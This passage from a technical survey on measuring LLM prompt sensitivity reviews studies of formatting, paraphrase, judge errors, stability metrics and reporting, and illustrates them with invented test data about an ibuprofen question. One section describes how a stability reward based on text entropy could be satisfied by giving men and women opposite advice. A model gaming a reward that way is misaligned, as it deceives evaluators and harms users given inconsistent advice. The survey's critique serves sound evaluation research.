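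Sadrieh summarises two early, often-cited studies of this spread. In FormatSpread, Sclar and colleagues varied only formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats, though typical gaps were smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues collected over 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

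### Equal scores with different answers

The ibuprofen example has only one question, so suppose that it belongs to an invented test of 100 questions. A model answers each question once under each of two wordings, with these results:

| Invented data | Right under the second wording | Wrong under the second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the first wording | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong under the first wording | 20 | 0 |

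Both wordings score 80 out of 100, so the standard deviation, the range and the performance drop rate are all zero. Yet 40 questions changed between right and wrong. If the model had got the same 20 questions wrong both times, the scores would be the same but no questions would have changed. If the errors under one wording were independent of the errors under the other, about 32 would have changed.

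*Per-item agreement* is the share of questions whose result stays the same, here 60%. When there are more than two wordings, many studies count only the questions whose result is the same under all of them, so the share falls as the number of wordings grows. A question that the model gets right with probability 0.9 under each wording has an 82% chance of a unanimous result with two wordings, but only 28% with twelve.

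Sadrieh compares the two levels directly. The *global span* is the gap in average accuracy between the best and worst templates, and the *local span* is the same gap computed for each question separately and then averaged. The global span can never exceed the local one. The *interaction fraction* is the part of the local span that does not show up in the averages:

interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span

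In the invented test, the global span is 0 and the local span is 0.4, so the interaction fraction is 100%. Sadrieh found an average of 54% across four small and medium-sized models and 11 datasets. Comparing the best and worst templates would therefore miss more than half of the variation on individual questions. The fraction was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. Dropping those templates would remove most of the variation there. On a dataset with a high fraction, no single template causes the variation. Sadrieh scored each answer by its overlap with a reference answer, so some of the variation may come from how the model phrased its answers.

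### Sensitivity and consistency for classifiers

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for tasks in which a model assigns one of C labels to each item. Both start from the label probabilities averaged over Q rewordings of the instruction, ρ₁ to ρ_Q:

p̄(y | x) = (1/Q) Σ p(y | x, ρ_q)

*Sensitivity* is the entropy of this average, divided by the largest value it could have:

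S(x) = H( p̄(· | x) ) / ln C

It is 0 if the model always gives the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. It needs no answer key. *Consistency* does need one, because it compares two items, x and x′, whose correct label is the same:

C(x, x′) = 1 − TV( p̄(· | x), p̄(· | x′) )

The sensitivity for the invented data is 0.72, but by the entropy calculation for norm-consistency, only 0.10 of this comes from the wording. The rest is sampling noise, which Errica and colleagues largely avoid by running models at temperature 0. A tester who samples answers would have to subtract the average entropy within each wording from this figure.

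Errica and colleagues interpret high consistency, when sensitivity is above zero, as a sign that the rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout a class. The measure can't fully support this, because averaging over the rewordings hides which one caused which mistake. Suppose 15 of 30 rewordings give one item the wrong label, and the other 15 give a second item the same wrong label. The consistency is then 1, the maximum, although no rewording affects both items.

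The tests covered four models on five datasets, with 30 rewordings each. Leaving out results with a sensitivity below 0.05, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03, so they capture different things. Adding a description of each label had mixed effects. On a three-label inference dataset, it cut Mixtral-8x7B's sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.01 and raised its accuracy score (micro-F1) from 0.67 to 0.79. On a two-label inference dataset, it raised Llama-3-70B's sensitivity from 0.16 to 0.21 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.57 to 0.51.

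Measuring sensitivity may be most useful for finding ambiguous instructions. In a task that involved sorting questions by the kind of answer they ask for, the ten questions with the highest sensitivity were all about dates. Errica and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that dates belong in the "Number" class. Correct labels on those ten questions, over 30 rewordings each, rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Some improvement was likely anyway because they had picked the ten worst questions, but an increase this large probably reflects the clearer instruction.

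### Model or scoring

A template can change how a model presents its answer without changing the answer itself. If the correct answer is "B" and the model writes "I have chosen option B", the scoring software may mark it wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from such scoring errors.

They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each and greedy decoding. They first scored the answers with the usual rigid methods. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. For questions about stories, they counted the words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Then they gave an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question and both answers, and asked whether the answers matched.

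On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation was 0.005 when the judge scored the answers. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but twelve values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. Their detailed results support the standard deviation of 0.005, so the range may be a misprint for 0.017.

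The table shows the average rank correlation between templates under both kinds of scoring. The last column gives the share of questions on which all 12 templates led to the same result. It comes from a separate check in which people labelled one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Same result under all 12 templates |
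|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods. The ARC-Challenge figure of 0.92 is very good. If the two closest models, whose average scores differ by 0.9 percentage points, swapped places under three of the twelve templates and nothing else changed, the figure would be about the same. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking remained unstable even with the judge. Hua and colleagues report 0.90 for that benchmark too, but that figure includes three proprietary models, which probably scored well above the others.

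The MATH results suggest that rule-based scoring is a problem only when the rules are poor. The software for that benchmark simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, and its scores were as stable as the judge's. The effect also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02.

But the human labels also show that the template affected whether Gemma-2 was right on 14% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions, although its average accuracy barely changed. Across all six benchmarks, the template affected correctness on 27% of questions. Hua and colleagues regard the other 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is reasonable when comparing average scores, but less so when relying on a single answer.

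The 27% may be somewhat too high, because a question counts as stable only if its label is the same under all 12 templates. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, 11% of stable questions would appear to change. On ARC-Challenge, the three people who labelled the answers agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.99), so most of the 14% is probably real. On NarrativeQA their kappa was only 0.69, so labelling errors could account for more of the changes.

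Sadrieh makes the opposite complaint, that scoring by option probabilities can hide sensitivity. The right option only has to remain slightly more probable than the others, so the score may stay the same even when the text the model would write changes a lot. Both complaints can be true. Accuracy can collapse just because a template numbers the options while the software looks up the probabilities of letters. Even when the software looks up the right strings, the score may not show that the model would have written something else entirely.

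### When a format error matters

A rigid parser is a poor test of whether a model can answer correctly. Format still matters when the answer has to be read by a program that expects a particular format, because the program will fail on a correct answer in the wrong one.

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, scored the two things separately. They asked eight open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result as JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. The output also had to include short phrases copied exactly from each item. They wrote four versions of the instructions and ran each three times at a temperature of 0.2.

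The share of Qwen2.5-7B outputs that met every requirement fell from 50.3% under the original instructions to 0.7% under one paraphrase, although the category stayed the same for 94% of items. In one example, the model listed the copied phrases without the brackets that JSON requires. Llama-3-8B's valid outputs also fell, from 51.0% to 8.8%, while Mistral-7B's stayed between 41% and 44% under all four versions of the instructions.

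Sampling noise can't explain these falls. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original instructions three times, Qwen2.5-7B's outputs were either all valid or all invalid for 91% of items. The small change in categories may also be partly due to the paraphrase, since the category stayed the same across all three runs for 98% of items, compared with 94% between the original and the paraphrase.

This model is fairly robust for a user reading the category on a screen, but under one of the four versions it is close to useless for a program that reads the JSON. The tester can report both results by scoring each output as right, wrong, or no readable answer. If most of the variation is in the third outcome, a more flexible parser may solve the problem, but it won't fix right answers that become wrong.

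### Errors made by parsers and judges

Let A be the true accuracy under one wording, f the share of right answers that the scorer rejects, and g the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

measured accuracy = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)g

Suppose true accuracy is 0.9 under every template, and the parser makes no mistakes except under one template, where it rejects 70% of correct answers. Measured accuracy under that template is 0.27. All of the apparent sensitivity comes from the parser, because f depends on the template.

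If a judge makes mistakes at about the same rate under every template, its errors shrink real differences between templates rather than create spread, as the extraction errors described earlier do. Here the differences are multiplied by 1 − f − g, so a small spread could partly reflect the judge's errors. Such errors are unlikely to explain much of Hua and colleagues' result, since their judge agreed closely with human labels (kappa 0.92 overall). Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA (0.67), but people agreed with one another only slightly better there.

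The choice of judge can still affect the measured sensitivity of a particular model. Hua and colleagues rescored the same ARC-Challenge answers with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The standard deviation hardly changed for most models, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash it was 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own answers.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) reply directly to Hua and colleagues in *JudgeSense*, which measures how sensitive the judges themselves are to wording. They gave 25 judges from six providers 880 items in four tasks: checking a fact, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. They gave each item to the judge four times, twice with one set of instructions and twice with a paraphrase. They calculated the effect of rewording as the judge's agreement across the two sets of instructions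 minus its agreement with itself on the same instructions.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the threshold that Bellibatlu and colleagues had set for practical importance. The loss was greatest for coherence ratings, roughly three times the next largest. The researchers do not interpret results for judges whose repeated runs agree less than 90% of the time. Rewording has less agreement to reduce in such judges, so noise can look like stability. For this reason, one judge appeared less sensitive to rewording when they ran it inside an agent harness.

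These results should carry some weight, but they do not overturn the findings of Hua and colleagues. Two of the four claims in *JudgeSense* did not hold up when Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between judges from the same company. The tasks in *JudgeSense* are also harder than the one Hua and colleagues used, where the judge was given the right answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. People who use an LLM to rate quality without a reference answer have more reason to worry.

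Smaller studies also find that a judge's instructions affect its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts for each of two judges on ten questions, with 20 runs per question. Changing the prompt affected how often the verdict flipped between runs and, for several questions, changed the majority verdict. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the two may not be fully equivalent. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) avoids this problem by testing judges only with typos, line breaks and synonyms. It treats a fully rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument, which the tester should validate separately.

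A tester who uses a judge should check a sample by hand, run the judge twice on some of the answers, and try a second version of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies several features that vary between judge prompts, including the judge's assigned role and the layout of the criteria. These could help the tester write the second version.

### Changes inside the model

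Another response to the claim that sensitivity is an artefact of scoring is to look for it inside the model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, start with the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer token. They mask different combinations of words in the question and recompute the log-odds each time. This lets them split the total into *interactions*, the contributions of particular groups of words. If S is a group of words and v(S′) is the log-odds when only the words in S′ remain visible, the interaction is:

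I_S = Σ over subsets S′ of S of (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′)

They then changed the template slightly, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and compared the interactions. When the model's answer changed, about half of the important interactions switched between supporting and opposing the correct answer. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions either switched or at least doubled or halved in size.

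Qin and colleagues regard this as hidden instability that output measures don't detect. It shows that a template can affect a model's calculations without affecting its answer. However, it is weak evidence about what users will experience, because the masked questions are unlike anything a user would send, and the starting point is an answer-token probability, a kind of score that Hua and colleagues distrust.

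The formula may also magnify small changes. For an interaction between four words, it adds and subtracts 16 log-odds values. If a new template shifts each of these independently by a typical amount δ, the interaction shifts by about 4δ. This could partly explain why interactions between many words were the least stable.

Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when prompts included worked examples. The effect of model size is less clear in output-based results. Sadrieh cites work by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation over prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

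### Robustness and task performance

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness depends mainly on how well a model has mastered the task. They ran nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets under 24 configurations, which varied the paraphrase, the number of worked examples, the temperature and the amount of added noise, such as random characters. A question counted as robust only if all 24 outputs were the same. Across all combinations of model and dataset, average performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

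Some of this link is unavoidable. If two wordings have the same accuracy A, the share of questions that can change between right and wrong is at most twice the smaller of A and 1 − A. This limit is 100% at 50% accuracy, but only 6% at 97% or 3%. Similarly, the standard deviation of accuracy cannot exceed √(A(1 − A)) when the average accuracy is A. That limit is 0.5 at an average of 50%, but 0.17 at 97% or 3%.

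Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested whether accuracy alone could explain how consistently the models answered. They compared the models with a random baseline that has the same accuracy but is equally likely to err on every question. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that models label as positive or negative, accuracy was 95% to 97%. The models gave the same answer in all 24 configurations for 81% to 94% of reviews, compared with 33% to 54% for the baseline.

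However, the baseline is easy to beat, because real questions are not equally hard. Consider a model that knows the answer to 90% of the reviews and guesses at random on the rest, with a new guess each time. Its accuracy is 95% and its consistency is 90%, within the range of the real models, even though it is unstable whenever it doesn't know the answer. This fits the paper's explanation that a model can answer an easy question however the tester phrases it. But it also means that high consistency on an easy dataset is weak evidence that a model is stable on the hard questions in it.

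The scoring method may also strengthen the link. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues told the models to give only the final answer and required an exact match, ignoring case and spacing. A model that sometimes adds an explanation would score lower on both accuracy and consistency, even if its choice never changed. The study also has no repeated runs of a single configuration, so some of the inconsistency may be sampling noise.

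The link between accuracy and robustness can disappear when accuracy is very low. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also analysed results from ToRR, a benchmark on tables of data, which defines robustness as 1 minus the average range of scores on each question. On FinQA, its financial question set, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness of the 14 models, at 63%, but an accuracy of 4%. Under that definition, a question that the model gets wrong every time counts as perfectly robust. Sadrieh avoids this by excluding questions that a model gets wrong under every template.

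Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness, since it will improve as performance does. But in their own results on BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed in accuracy by only about one percentage point, while the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. Most of the 92.4% may reflect differences between easy and hard datasets, which don't help someone choose between two models for the same task.

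## Choosing among the functionals, testing the choice and reporting it

Each functional ignores some differences between answers, so two functionals can rank the same models in opposite orders. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, where their framework, the Stability-Aware Generalization Objective (SAGO), applies several functionals to the same models and prompts.

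They tested eleven models on six sets of open-ended questions, taking 16 questions from each. The rewordings varied the politeness from lavish thanks to insults, added stray spaces, punctuation and capitals, changed the length, or turned questions into commands. For each functional X, Δ(i, v) is the change in X between the original version of question i and variant v. Omar and colleagues divide it by a constant R, which is the largest possible change or, for unbounded measures, a value based on the range they observed. The instability of question i is the root mean square over all variants:

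s(i) = √( average over v of (Δ(i, v) / R)² )

It is zero only if no variant changes X, and squaring gives large changes more weight than a plain average would. A model's score is the average of s(i) over the questions. These are the scores for the three commercial models, where lower means more stable:

| Model | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 |
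| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 |

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the runs of up to four words that two texts share. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears more stable than GPT-5.4 on BLEU but less stable on BERTScore. Given 96 questions per model and the published standard deviations, neither difference looks like chance. Omar and colleagues note that BLEU may penalise harmless paraphrasing, so GPT-5.4 may vary more in phrasing but less in content than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

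The reversal could also be partly an artefact of very short answers. They could explain why Gemini's BLEU instability varies widely between questions (a standard deviation of 0.28) while its BERTScore instability hardly varies (0.02). Without a correction, BLEU gives a three-word answer a score of zero even against itself, so replacing it with a different three-word answer would appear as no change. This is only a guess, because the questions call for paragraph-length answers, but reading a few answers would settle it.

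Other pairs of functionals disagree even more. GPT-5.4 is the most stable of the eleven models by BERTScore, but the least stable of the nine measured by the entropy of their next-token probabilities. Its value is 0.154, while the eight open models have values of at most 0.012.

How a tester pools the questions can also reverse a ranking. Llama-3.1-8B has a published total BLEU score of 0.630, slightly worse than the 0.608 of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B (lower is better). With 16 questions per dataset, the total should equal the plain average of the six dataset scores, which is 0.585 for the 8B model, better than the smaller model's. The published total is consistent with a calculation in which Natural Questions supplied about three-quarters of the questions. The totals for Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B show the same discrepancy. This weakens the paper's claim that larger models are no more stable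 than smaller ones, but it doesn't affect the three commercial models.

### Testing against a tolerance

Almost any set of rewordings will change some answers, so it is more useful to ask whether the instability is large enough to matter. Omar and colleagues choose a tolerance ε and use a one-sided t-test to check whether the average instability exceeds it:

t = (average of s(i) − ε) / standard error of that average

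Omar and colleagues use a main tolerance of 0.05, or 5% of each functional's nominal range. All eleven models exceed it on BERTScore. At a tolerance of 0.10, only four do, and GPT-5.4 is not among them. A tester who picked the tolerance after seeing the scores could therefore reach either verdict on GPT-5.4. Omar and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing results for three tolerances.

A tolerance of 5% is probably loose for BERTScore. The published values appear to be raw scores, and two unrelated English sentences get a raw score of about 0.83 with the same encoder. The usable range is therefore about 0.17 wide, and a change of 0.05 covers nearly a third of the distance from an identical answer to an unrelated one. GPT-5.4's instability is about 33% of that distance, and Gemini's is about 62%. Gemma-4-E4B's instability of 0.178 would mean that its answers to the reworded prompts resembled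 its original answers about as little as unrelated sentences resemble each other. Before calling that model unstable, a tester should check its answers for a technical fault.

SAGO's score has no noise floor. Omar and colleagues run the models at temperature 0, compare each new answer with one baseline answer, and count the whole difference as instability, although repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0.

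Omitting the noise floor would matter more with sampled answers. Suppose a model complies with a norm 90% of the time under every wording, and a tester estimates each rate from 20 answers. The root-mean-square difference between two estimates is √(2 × 0.09 / 20), or about 0.095. The model would exceed the 5% tolerance even though the wording had no effect.

The test's null hypothesis is that the instability is within the tolerance, so an unstable model may pass just because the tester asked too few questions. To show that a model is stable, the tester needs an equivalence test, in which too little data makes the model less likely to pass.

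### The model that never changes its answer

A model can have low variance without being robust. The model mentioned earlier that replies "Ask your doctor" to every prompt would get a perfect score of zero on every SAGO measure that compares the text of its answers, because all of SAGO's rewordings are control perturbations. Omar and colleagues accept that a model must also perform well, but accuracy cannot be scored separately on questions that have no agreed answer.

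For questions that have a correct answer, Sadrieh's rule of excluding those that a model gets wrong under every template is a partial remedy. It removes the credit for failing consistently, but not the credit for giving every question the same answer. For example, a model that always picks option B on a multiple-choice test with a fixed order of options is right under every template when B is correct and wrong under every template otherwise. The rule excludes the questions it gets wrong, and the variance on the rest is zero.

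More questions also remain as the number of templates grows. A model that guesses afresh among four options each time will answer 94% of questions correctly at least once in ten templates. Two models' scores may therefore be based on different questions.

A better remedy is to include target perturbations. Rauba and colleagues did this with prompts that asked for recommendations on a patient's risk of heart disease under British clinical guidelines. Their control perturbations changed the patient's name or a detail irrelevant to the guidelines. Their target perturbations changed facts such as cholesterol or diabetes status, so that the patient moved to a different level of risk. They ran a permutation test on each perturbation and counted a change as detected if the p-value was below a threshold α. This gives two rates:

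false positive rate = share of control perturbations with p < α

true positive rate = share of target perturbations with p < α

Raising α never lowers either rate. Plotting one rate against the other for every α gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen target perturbation has a lower p-value than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half.

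If a model always gives the same answer, its answers before and after any perturbation are identical, so every shuffle produces the same discrepancy as the real split and every p-value is 1. The test therefore detects no target perturbations, and the model's AUC is 0.5, the same as for a model that answers at random regardless of the prompt.

The best model can depend on the false positive rate the user will accept. Among the models that Rauba and colleagues compared, Phi-3 had the highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B had the highest at 5%. The AUC does not show such differences because it covers the whole curve, including false positive rates that nobody would accept. Rauba and colleagues recommend using the AUC only to compare models on the same set of perturbations.

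Measuring low false positive rates requires many control perturbations. With 20 controls, one false alarm makes the rate 5%, so a limit of 1% allows none. Even if no control perturbation affects the answers, a valid test at α = 0.05 will flag up to about 5% of the controls. A false positive rate clearly above α is evidence that irrelevant details affect the model.

The two rates don't show whether the answers changed in the right direction. The tester could check this in the invented data by adding the earlier target perturbation, "I stopped my blood thinner a year ago. Can I take ibuprofen?", as wording 6. Suppose only 2 of the 20 answers advise against ibuprofen, compared with 18 under wording 1. The total variation is then 0.8, and the answers move in the direction the new facts require.

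With the simple encoder used earlier, the answers to wording 6 have an average similarity of 0.918 to the answers to wording 1, compared with 0.95 for the answers to wording 5. If the tester pooled all the wordings into one stability score, the model's correct response to wording 6 would lower the score more than its dangerous response to wording 5. Reported separately, the average total variation is 0.125 for the control perturbations and 0.8 for the target perturbation. Both values would be zero for the model that always says "Ask your doctor".

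The same test can help choose a functional. The tester keeps the model and its answers fixed, applies each candidate functional, and compares their true positive rates at the same false positive rate. The tester should then check the choice on a second set of perturbations, because the chosen functional may have scored best on the first set by chance.

### Training a model on its stability score

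A model trained to improve a stability score can learn to raise the score without giving more consistent advice. The reward that Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) used in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* has this weakness. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on questions about jobs and investments, each in a male and a female version. Their method has the model write several answers, scores them, and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

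The score is a weighted sum of two parts. One rewards answers with high entropy, which here measures how varied the symbols in a single text are. The other rewards a small gap in entropy between the answers to the male and female versions. But entropy depends only on how often each symbol occurs, so "Take ibuprofen, not paracetamol" and "Take paracetamol, not ibuprofen" have identical entropy. A model that gave one answer to men and the other to women would get the full reward for consistency.

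For job questions, the average entropy was 4.56 for the male versions and 4.62 for the female versions before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. For investment questions, the gap between the two versions shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. Prabhune and colleagues conclude that training made the model more consistent, but they evaluated the model with the same entropy measure they had used as the reward. They acknowledge that entropy may not fully capture the kind of consistency that users value.

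There was also little measurable inconsistency to remove. Neither gap was statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16). Chance alone would produce two or three significant differences at the 5% level among the 51 individual questions tested, and there were three before training and two afterwards.

Sadrieh compared several training methods on four models and evaluated them on datasets held out from training. One method, PPCL, penalises the JS divergence between a model's output distributions under different templates. It made the outputs more consistent on data like the training data, but not on the test data.

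Sadrieh's own methods do not train on a stability score. They compute a gradient for each template, which indicates how to adjust every parameter of the model. For 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite directions, so a plain average would partly cancel them. Sadrieh instead finds the dominant direction for each parameter and averages only the gradients that agree with it. When training updated all of a model's parameters, this nearly halved the variance across templates for individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. The evidence comes from one master's thesis, but it suggests that a stability score can improve without being the training target.

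Stability can also improve while accuracy falls, as it did in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. Developers who train on one functional should therefore evaluate the model with a different one, on new kinds of perturbation, and check target perturbations and accuracy as well.

### Average, upper quantile and worst case

After choosing a functional, the tester still has to combine its values for different wordings. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, argue that average safety scores conceal rare failures, and recommend also measuring the variance and the worst part of the distribution. Over several rounds of conversation, their test adds pressures such as a deadline, a deception or a conflict of interest. These change the prompt more than a paraphrase does, and some add facts that could justify different advice.

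Jamshidi and colleagues also track drift, the distance between the risk scores of successive answers. Like norm-consistency, drift gives a perfect score to a model whose advice is equally harmful every time.

Reporting the worst case avoids the averaging problem but, as noted earlier, the result depends on the number of wordings. To see how, let F(t) be the share of all possible wordings that reduce compliance by t or less. If the tester draws K wordings at random, the chance that even the worst of them reduces compliance by no more than t is:

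P(worst of K ≤ t) = F(t)^K

Unless F(t) is 0 or 1, this probability shrinks as K grows, so a longer search tends to find a larger drop. Sampling noise also makes the largest observed drop grow with K, because more wordings give more chances for an unlucky batch of answers. The last column of the table shows the effect of sampling noise alone, for a model whose true compliance rate is 0.9 under every wording, with 20 answers collected for each.

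| Wordings tried | Typical rank of the worst one | Chance of including one of the worst 5% | Average of the lowest observed rate, with no wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87th percentile | 23% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 97th percentile | 64% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 99th percentile | 99% | 0.70 |

Two published worst cases are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of wordings and answers. The tester can remove the bias due to noise by collecting fresh answers to the wording that came out worst and reporting the rate from those alone.

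An upper quantile, such as the drop that 95% of wordings do not exceed, is easier to compare between studies. It is a fixed property of the set of possible wordings, so trying more of them makes the estimate more precise instead of steadily raising it. But estimating it takes many wordings. The tester must try 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 5%, so the five in the running example give almost no information about that quantile.

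Even the worst result among randomly sampled wordings may be too optimistic against an attacker, who can search for a rare wording that a random sample would almost never include. Omar and colleagues similarly caution that 16 questions per dataset may be too few to find rare failures.

### The running example under different functionals

All results in this table come from the same 100 invented answers to wordings 1 to 5. The embedding figures use the simple encoder without style differences.

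| Functional or test | Result (invented data) | What an auditor might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance | 0.80 | One answer in five breaks the norm |
| Flip rate against wording 1, one answer each | 28% | The model is very sensitive to wording |
| The same, minus the noise floor | 4 percentage points | The model is hardly sensitive to wording |
| Share of variance due to wording | 15% | Most of the variation is random |
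| Embedding stability across wordings | 0.967 | The answers are nearly the same |
| Question-form consistency (QF-C) | 0.90 | The model easily passes the published threshold of 0.6 |
| Average total variation from wording 1 | 0.125 | Rewording has a moderate effect |
| Largest total variation from wording 1 | 0.40 | At least one wording is dangerous |
| Separate tests of wordings 2 to 5, corrected | Lowest p-value 0.055 | No single rewording has a significant effect |
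| One test of all five wordings | p ≈ 0.005 | Wording affects compliance |

SAGO's root mean square also gives two conflicting results. It is 0.21 for the change in compliance from wording 1, more than four times the 5% tolerance, but 0.03, within the tolerance, for 1 minus the average embedding similarity to the answers for wording 1.

Every row of the table is calculated correctly, but the functionals measure different things. A tester responsible for patient safety most needs to know that half of the answers to "Surely it's fine to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?" omit the warning. Of the numbers in the table, only the largest total variation clearly indicates a problem with one wording, and it doesn't show whether compliance rose or fell. The original list of five compliance rates shows both the problem and the direction of the change, and is shorter than the table.

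An auditor should still be cautious about the drop under wording 5. It is the worst result among five wordings, and the approximate 95% confidence interval for the drop from wording 1 is 14 to 66 percentage points. Correcting for four comparisons widens the interval to 7 to 73 points. If 100 new answers to each of the two wordings gave the same rates, the uncorrected interval would narrow to 29 to 51 points.

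### Matching the functional to the purpose

The choice is easier if the tester first writes down what decision the result will affect.

| Purpose | Main functional | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Check a safety rule | Compliance rate for each wording | Refusals, and fresh answers to the worst wording |
| Predict what typical users will see | Average compliance or accuracy, weighted by how often users write each kind of prompt | An upper quantile of the drop |
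| Choose between models on a benchmark | Accuracy averaged over templates | Rank correlation between templates |
| Rely on individual answers | Flip rate for each question, minus the noise floor | Accuracy on the same questions |
| Test consistency on questions with no agreed answer | Verdict agreement within and across wordings | The number of changes in each direction |
| Detect any change in free text after a prompt is edited | MMD or energy distance, with a permutation test | A sample of answers that a person has read |
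| Keep the content and style of answers similar | Embedding stability within and across wordings | The encoder's scores for pairs with known differences |
| Supply answers to another program | Share of outputs the program can read | Accuracy of the readable outputs |
| Check that the model responds to relevant facts | True and false positive rates | Whether each change was in the expected direction |

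For some purposes, the tester doesn't need to measure prompt sensitivity. If a company always sends the same template and users choose only from a menu, the tester needs only the accuracy or compliance rate for that template. Other wordings matter only if the company may later edit the template.

A tester with several purposes should report several functionals. Averaging them into one score would hide where they disagree and make the result depend on arbitrary weights. Omar and colleagues also recommend comparing profiles of scores instead of a single ranking.

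### What to report

Another tester should be able to repeat the measurement and see which choices affected the result. That requires the following:

1. The full text of the prompts, how the tester made the perturbations, and the label given to each one (control, target or disputed) before anyone looked at the answers.
2. The checks on meaning, including any similarity cut-off, whether it applies to raw or rescaled scores, how many rewordings failed, and how many a person reviewed.
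3. The number of questions, of wordings per question and of answers per wording, with separate counts for refusals and answers that were cut off.
4. The exact model version, date, temperature, system message, length limit and, for open models, numerical precision.
5. The encoder or judge, with its version and instructions. For an encoder, this includes its scores on pairs that differ by a negation or a number. For a judge, it includes its agreement with human labels.
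6. The noise floor for every wording, from repeated runs under the same settings, even at temperature 0.
7. Confidence intervals that reflect the choice of questions and wordings as well as repeated sampling, along with the number of tests and any correction for it.
8. The functional, the rule for pooling its values, and the tolerance, all fixed before the tester collected any answers, with a reason for the tolerance in terms of what would matter to a user.

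For the ibuprofen question, the 10-point margin used earlier for the equivalence test might be a suitable tolerance. Twenty answers per wording are too few to pass that test, so the correct entry for wordings 2 and 4 is "undecided", not "stable".
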